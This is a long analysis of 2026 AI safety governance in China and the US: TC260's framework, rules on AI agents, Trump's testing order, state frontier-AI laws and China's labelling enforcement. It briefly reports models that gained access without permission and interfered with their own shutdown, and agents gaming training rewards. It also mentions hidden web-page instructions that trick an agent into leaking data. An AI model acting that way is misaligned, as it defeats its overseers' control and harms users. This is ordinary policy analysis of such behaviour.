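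TC260 now considers cyberattacks in which nobody intends harm. An agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack a computer system to finish the job, and in a severe case this could cause widespread damage without warning. The preface also raises recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps make better AI. TC260 says this process has begun to speed up and could exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

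The framework covers much more than these dangers, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. For example, it counts foreign export controls as a risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority", while making risk prevention its starting point and goal. Like the five-year plan, it does not settle which comes first when the two conflict.

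### How the guidance turns into standards

None of the three versions is binding. State television introduced version 3.0 as a guiding document rather than a mandatory law. Wen agreed but called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its version into technical standards much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

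So far, however, the finished standards have mostly dealt with less extreme problems. Labelling, for example, helps people recognise fake videos but does not stop a model from helping with a weapon. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks either, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Officials admit that testing has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden "back doors" in open-source components, and to check how strong a model's safeguards are. Another contributor, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators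 make spot checks.

### The May 2026 opinions on AI agents

OpenClaw, an agent that people can install on their own computers or rented servers, made agents an urgent subject in China in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the official reaction. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, and the title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

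On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) jointly issued opinions on AI agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes a translation. The opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This would cover a program that books a trip or operates a machine, but not a chatbot that only answers questions.

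The opinions sort an agent's decisions into three levels:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them;
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Users must be able to know what the agent decides at the third level, and they keep the final say over those decisions. The agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised.

The opinions call for clear boundaries between the levels but do not assign particular actions to them. One designer might let a holiday-booking agent compare flights by itself, require it to ask permission before paying, and leave the signing of an insurance contract to the user. Another could reasonably let the agent pay for anything below a set price.

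The government wants to use agents in scientific research, industry, consumption, public welfare and social governance. These areas include factories, energy, finance, health care, education, transport, the courts and public security. The opinions fit the AI Plus programme, which is mainly about adoption. Much of the text concerns better models, shared technical protocols and a network through which agents can find and identify one another.

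The rules give less attention to severe risks. The three agencies want research on preventing loss of operational control, tools to detect and block an agent's forbidden actions, and measures against automated attacks. They also worry about agents that encourage emotional dependence in children and elderly people. Geopolitechs observes that catastrophic risk is less central to the rules than to many American discussions of AI safety.

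### Whether the opinions are enforceable

Under the translated text of the opinions, the CAC and other regulators are to introduce filing requirements, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors, in accordance with laws, regulations and standards. A company that sells a diagnostic agent to hospitals therefore has no new filing duty until a regulator creates one or applies an existing rule. Some descriptions make the opinions sound like regulations. Geopolitechs, for instance, writes that sensitive sectors "will face filing requirements, testing, product recalls".

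For less risky uses, such as entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. They also propose credit ratings for companies in the industry, with "lawful disciplinary actions" for conduct such as hiding defects. But companies can choose whether to participate in the ratings, and any punishment would need a basis in another law.

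The opinions are thus not enforceable against companies on their own, and a user could not sue because an agent ignored the right to a final say. But existing law still applies, so a company that offers the public an agent built on a generative model may have to register it like a chatbot. The opinions also support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and public security, and companies will have to comply with any that regulators adopt.

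### The planned AI law

The government has promised broader legislation. On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that China would speed up work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave more detail at a press conference on 3 November, according to 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026).

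Wang described a "foundational, comprehensive" law supplemented by more specific legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards and ethical rules would cover AI systems from development to use. The government would review the rules periodically and promptly adjust those that no longer fit. It would also support regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision and with more room for mistakes.

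Wang said that the government would encourage companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. Several US states already require frontier developers to do some of this. Wang announced no penalty for Chinese companies that don't disclose this information, and no date for the law.

Legal scholars have proposed stricter rules to legislators. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined changes to its model AI law that would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against them. The same duties would apply to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have called for emergency procedures and for accountability when extreme risks materialise. In the spring of 2026, Concordia AI thought that any future law had become more likely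 to address such risks, but that it was unclear whether there would be a law at all. The NDRC's two announcements make a law more likely but do not specify whether it will include these duties.

### How seriously Beijing takes severe risks

One reading is that China's concern is real and is gradually entering its standards system. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who urged it to anticipate frontier risks. In April TC260 listed agent safety and AI safeguards among its priorities for the year. In September Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington that AI must remain under human control. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* was more cautious in May, saying that the subject had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the leaders had not made up their minds about it.

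The opposite reading is that regulators still care mainly about content and that companies treat safety as compliance. Sheehan and Singer take the framework seriously, but they say that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules and probably will continue to do so. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in the Chinese industry concentrate on practical matters such as chip restrictions, registration, content and copyright. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

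The framework is probably aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although it could also be a diplomatic gesture, since TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese and released version 3.0 shortly before Xi met Trump. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience because China released it at the cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and took a different AI initiative to the United Nations a week later. The first version had also already led to Chinese standards. Their argument applies equally well to version 3.0, which TC260 launched at the cybersecurity week too.

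Many Chinese experts worry less about loss of control because they think the frightening scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. This is a sensible way to design an agent, but the limits protect people only if the agent cannot get around them. The argument is less reassuring after the incidents described in version 3.0, in which models obtained access without permission and interfered with their own shutdown.

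Chinese officials who accept the danger may still reject the remedies that some Americans propose. When American AI leaders called for slower frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* The government may be concerned about control and still oppose a slowdown because it suspects that one would preserve America's lead. But the ministry's response suggests that the government will prefer standards and testing to limits on how capable models may become.

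### What Chinese developers test and publish

The state-run institute CAICT has the broadest official testing programme. Its published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations (invented facts) and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark. The tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the rest.

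CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Companies may have put most of their effort into the content that regulators test, but harmful tasks may also be harder to refuse, especially when each step looks innocent. CAICT does not name the systems it tests, so customers cannot use the results to choose a safer one.

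Coding models showed a similar weakness. The think tank that had ranked loss of control fairly low found that most of the models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Research outside the official programme goes further on severe risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing these risks, and a companion report assessed more than 20 models in seven risk areas, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Concordia AI also monitors frontier models regularly. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

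In February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety under an industry alliance. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, has noted that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Such statements are easy to make, and companies face no penalty for failing to live up to them.

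Companies' handling of their own products is better evidence. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in which the developer widened access step by step instead of publishing everything at once. In October, it reported that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks, that DeepSeek was working to stop agents from gaming their training rewards, and that ByteDance had created a safety department. The registration rules require none of these steps, but commercial motives may explain them, since business customers have good reason to avoid agents that cheat or attack other systems.

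Such safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, which many Chinese developers publish. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove the protections from such a model and that its developer cannot fix every copy. The new framework lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, but it has no legal force of its own. Two law scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models, with the strictest treatment for those that could do serious harm if misused. They think China still lacks adequate ways to judge these risks or track where the models go.

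## The June 2026 executive order and the state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. The federal government lets developers volunteer their most capable models for testing under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Members of Congress are debating whether a national law should replace the state laws.

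### How 90 days became 30

The order was a response to models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. An earlier draft would have given the government access to such models for 90 days, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives but called off the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way", according to PBS.

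The president had reportedly just received calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions these calls but not what the callers asked for.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, this time without a ceremony. It kept much of the rest of the earlier version, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it called such oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation.

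### What the agencies may do

The order's full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The testing programme has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
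2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, and the order sets no interval between their access and the public's. Several summaries, including Sheehan's, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

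Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order does not authorise any agency to create a licence or approval requirement, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government. It also does not change the agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department can still use export controls against a model, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no stated role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work and only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nevertheless expected CAISI to take part because of its extensive technical expertise.

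The order's classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI's separate agreements with developers also cover biological and chemical weapons.

The rest of the order concerns defence. The Treasury is to set up the clearinghouse, where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Attorney General is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order provides no new money for these measures, but they could help people who never use a chatbot.

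### Secret tests and voluntary auditors

The agencies had 60 days to design the programme. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the details were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

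The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may also share its model with foreign governments.

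Conner calls the programme a "de facto" licensing system. The order's wording suggests otherwise, but a developer might find it hard to refuse a government that controls exports and is also a potential customer. Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge how voluntary the programme is in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. Publishing a hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train for it. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker one for withholding the rules on who takes part.

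On 29 September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord that Trump signed with the heads or senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Its main commitments, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, are for each company to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making these steps law.

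The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord now has deadlines. Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. A company that missed a deadline would not be fined, but it would face embarrassment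 and perhaps the president's anger.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the three state laws. It relies mainly on disclosure and is less strict than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has the most duties.

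The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from particular causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition does not cover job losses, discrimination, or a chatbot that harms one user.

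A large frontier developer in California has to do the following:

- It must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft. It must also follow this framework.
- Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment and describes any role that outside evaluators had.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally.
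- It must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

California lets each company set its own safety thresholds, whereas in China's registration tests the state decides what a model may say and how often it must comply. California's approach suits a technology that regulators don't fully understand, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, so that they have fewer commitments to violate.

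New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a similar structure. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect. The two laws compare as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
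| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required |

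If a developer discovered a critical incident on 1 March 2027, New York would normally expect a report by 4 March and California by 16 March. A developer operating in both states would have to prepare its report by the earlier deadline anyway, so the strictest state's deadline can determine how quickly developers prepare reports for the others.

Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Large frontier developers must be audited every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its published procedures, which a state official would struggle to do just by reading the framework. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors a year earlier,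 but they can abandon that promise without breaking any law.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The prospect of a public enforcement case and the documents themselves may matter more, since journalists, investors and courts can compare the documents with what a company did.

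### Does the 10^26 threshold cover the strongest models?

Legislators chose computing power as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because the models trained with the most computing power have usually been the most capable. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which gives reason to doubt that computing power still works as a measure. Public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

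A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would fall a fifth below California's threshold, so it would not legally be a frontier model even if it were the best in the world at finding software flaws. If the company that trained it had never trained a larger one, the company would not be a frontier developer either, and SB 53 would not apply to it.

Anthropic is probably in a better position than this imaginary company. If it has trained even one model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it would still have to publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. But the duty to publish a report before release applies to each new frontier model, and California's definition of a critical safety incident also refers to frontier models. A model below the threshold could therefore escape both the pre-release report and incident reporting, even if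 it were more capable than a covered model.

Kaplan's statement does not prove that most Claude models are outside the law, because Anthropic may have counted differently from California. The state counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that builds a new model on top of an old one must also include the old model's training. Several runs that are each below 10^26 could therefore add up to more than that.

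Better algorithms will widen the gap in any case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that they reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A fixed compute threshold would gradually miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

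California's legislature anticipated some of this. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. One remedy would be to lower the compute threshold, which would cover more models that are harmless, although the revenue threshold would still spare small companies the heaviest duties. Another would be to define frontier models by what they can do.

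The June order takes this second approach, since a model qualifies based on its results on the NSA's cyber test, regardless of what it cost to train. But capability is harder to know in advance, because a developer can't test a model until it exists. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A law could use both measures and cover any model that exceeds either threshold.

### The fight over preemption

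The administration's December 2025 order against state AI laws has led to action in court. The Justice Department intervened in support of xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's law concerns unfair decisions about individuals, so the case will not directly settle whether California may regulate catastrophic risk. The June order does not mention state laws.

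The most developed proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft appeared in early June. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity among the other subjects it covered.

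Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks and in July introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the draft's commerce provisions.

The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Capitol Releases, which collects announcements from Congress, says the bill has narrower preemption and sharper auditing and reporting rules than the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill.

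Even narrower preemption would affect the three state laws. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte describes the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A binding federal law would extend protection to people in the other 47 states, but Californians could lose some, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the FRONTIER Act gives them no way to report a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises that omission and the preemption clause.

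There is a reasonable case for one national standard, because three sets of deadlines and definitions create extra work without necessarily making anyone safer, and a model released in California reaches the whole country. California's legislators accepted similar reasoning within their own state when they used SB 53 to bar cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. State laws, however, have the advantage of already existing. If Congress overrides them with a weak law, or with one that a federal agency doesn't enforce, states could no longer fill the gap.

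The Senate has considered both stronger and milder measures. In September its negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. Later that month two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a narrower disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

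By 29 September the wider talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. In early December the state laws still stood, and the new federal deadlines came from the voluntary accord.

### What industry influence can and cannot explain

Technology companies spend heavily on American politics. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying in 2025. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

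Changes to the rules themselves are more informative. The June order's testing period shrank by two-thirds after technology leaders called the president. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that cut both maximum fines by 90%.

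These figures do not prove that the companies caused the changes. Trump dislikes regulation and might have shortened the testing period without any calls. Hochul may have wanted New York's law to resemble California's, where the maximum fine was already $1 million. Measuring the effect of lobbying would require knowing what each politician would have done without it.

Spending totals have other weaknesses as evidence. Lobbying reports do not show how much Meta spent lobbying on frontier AI and how much on subjects such as children's safety or advertising. Committees also give to candidates who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation may reflect the candidate's earlier views. Some of the most effective influence, such as a telephone call from a former adviser, costs almost nothing and would not appear in a spending total.

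Not every revision favoured the industry. After hearing from outside groups, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act strengthened its audits and narrowed its preemption of state laws, even though many companies want a broad override. Illinois adopted audits that California lacks. Companies have better access than most citizens, but they do not always agree with one another or get their way.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

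Trump's explanation for cancelling the May signing is the most common argument in Washington against AI regulation. Its proponents say that Chinese companies will overtake American companies if the Americans have to wait for tests and write reports, and that the country that leads in AI will have an economic and military advantage over the other. In September Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, with no second place.

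The argument depends on how much a rule slows companies down. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and every release has to wait 30 days for a test. If the developer keeps working on its next model during the wait, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. With a 90-day wait, it falls to three months, so the cut Trump made was significant. But the American government and the developer would have the model during the wait, which limits the effect on military uses.

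A rule that slowed the training of each new model would set developers back further, because the delays would add up. Lost revenue could have a similar effect if it left a company with less to invest. The race argument is therefore stronger against limits on training than against disclosure laws such as SB 53, which requires companies to write and publish documents, many of which large developers already produced.

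Sheehan answers the race argument with the example of China, whose companies thrived under regulation. Sheehan writes that China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. When the rules on generative AI took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to grow. In early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 model shook Silicon Valley's confidence and helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks.

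This is good evidence that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but much weaker evidence that regulation does not slow progress. Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the early delays that testing caused. Sheehan does not claim that the rules caused China's progress, and attributes far more of it to capital, researchers and computing power.

The comparison also has a gap that Sheehan does not discuss. China's registration rules exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese laboratory can train the most powerful model it can afford without registering it. China's experience is therefore most relevant to tests before release, such as those in Trump's order, and less relevant to restrictions on training.

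Enforcement may matter as much as the rules themselves. Sheehan thinks Chinese enforcement went more smoothly because regulators had direct experience with companies. American regulators other than CAISI will struggle to get that experience, in Sheehan's view, so a similar rule could cause longer delays in the United States. But Sheehan also considers the serious American proposals far less burdensome than China's rules, and thinks that checking companies' claims could increase public trust and adoption.

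The size of the American lead further weakens the race argument. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading by a lot", and a short test threatens a large lead less than a small one. American developers sometimes accept delays that no law requires. The day before the White House accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

Large Californian developers have also been regulated since January 2026, when the disclosure law SB 53 began to apply to them. In June, Sheehan judged that American companies had regained some of their advantage during the previous year because they had more capital and computing power. Five months is a short trial, but the law has not produced the loss of leadership that opponents of regulation predict.

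## Penalties in practice: China's labelling cases and California's suit against OpenAI

In April 2026, China's CAC announced sanctions on three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the way it tests its models. The CAC had already imposed its sanctions when it announced them, while California must first persuade a court. Because a missing label is much less serious than a cyberattack, the two cases are better evidence of how the procedures differ than of how harsh each government is.

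### The duty to label AI-generated content

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, requires two kinds of label. Visible labels mark content as AI-made for the people seeing or hearing it. Hidden labels record the same fact in the file's metadata, along with a name or code for the service and a number for the content. A mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), adds technical detail and sample labels.

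If someone uses an AI app to make a video of a flood that never happened, the app must show a label at the start of the video and include one in any copy the user downloads. If the user posts the video on a social network, the network must check the metadata for a hidden label and add its own notice. When there is no hidden label but the user says that AI made the video, the notice must warn that the video may be AI-generated. If the user says nothing either, but the network detects signs of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI content. App stores must also check an app's labelling before listing it.

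A user can ask for a file without a visible label, which a film studio might need. The company must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling it, and keep a record of the transaction for at least six months. Someone could misuse this exception to deceive people, but the record would help investigators find them.

The Measures set no penalties of their own. Regulators have to use other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

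### The action against Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng

The CAC announced the ByteDance case on 28 April 2026. Jianying is a video editor known abroad as CapCut, Maoxiang lets people create and talk to virtual characters, and Jimeng generates images and video. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that inspectors found the three products did not label AI content effectively. It does not report which labels were missing or how much content lacked them.

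The CAC directed its local offices to summon the operators, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). The offices ordered ByteDance to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on generative AI services and the labelling Measures.

Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties. Neither Reuters nor Jiang mentions a fine for the company, the removal of any product or an appeal. Chinese administrative law generally lets a company ask a higher authority to reconsider a penalty, or challenge it in court. But ByteDance has little reason to contest a warning, because it needs the same regulator to register its future AI services.

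### The regulator's tools and how often it uses them

The CAC's mildest tool is the summons, a meeting at which officials tell a company what to correct. Regulators can also order corrections, issue warnings, impose fines, remove an app from stores or close a service. In 2025 local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, or about one fine for every eleven summonses, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These totals cover all of the CAC's internet work, including data protection and online content, so they are only a rough guide to how it treats AI companies.

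Regulators began enforcing the labelling rules within three months. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for apps without proper labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 it targeted people who post unlabelled content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

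The Cyberspace Administration of China also runs campaigns, in which offices across the country concentrate on one set of problems for several months. It began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026, and reported the results of the first phase in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and those of the second in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| Action | AI products, sites or apps | Accounts | Items removed |
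|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled content, February 2026 | No figure | 13,421 | More than 543,000 |
| Campaign, first phase (notice of 6 July 2026) | More than 14,000 | More than 26,000 | More than 6 million |
| Campaign, second phase (notice of 2 September 2026) | More than 2,400 | More than 49,000 | More than 5.61 million |

The campaign totals cover more than labelling. The first phase also covered unregistered models, weak content filters and the poisoning of training data. The second dealt with false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. Some of its targets were plainly deceptive, such as fake disaster footage and virtual presenters that misled elderly people into buying goods. Others offended official taste, such as AI rewrites of *Journey to the West* with lurid plots. The notices give no error rate, so nobody outside the CAC can tell how much lawful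 content the platforms removed.

Platforms and app stores do much of the enforcement themselves. During the first phase, Huawei began checking registration and labelling when it reviewed apps for its store. Such a check can keep an unlabelled app from reaching users without any official penalty.

Individual cases show more about how the CAC chooses a sanction. On 15 September 2026 it published ten recent enforcement cases, without the companies' full names or the size of any fine. Six companies or institutions received fines, all for failures in cybersecurity or the handling of data. The two AI cases ended differently:

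- A company in Sichuan ran a small program inside WeChat that generated text and images with neither visible nor hidden labels. It had also skipped a required security assessment. Regulators ordered the program offline.
- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models, also without an assessment. Regulators issued a warning, ordered corrections and punished the people responsible.

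Losing a product can hurt a small company far more than a fine. ByteDance, by contrast, got the chance to correct its products. The CAC may be gentler with large companies, but the Sichuan company had also skipped its security assessment, which could explain its harsher sanction.

### Higher fines under the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 January 2026, regulators have been able to impose larger fines. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.49 million). The increase matters for AI because the AI rules themselves set no fines.

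The higher maximum fine lets the CAC threaten larger penalties, but it is a poor guide to what companies face in practice for a missing label. The CAC acted against ByteDance almost four months after the amendment took effect, and it cited the Cybersecurity Law without announcing a fine.

### California's suit against OpenAI

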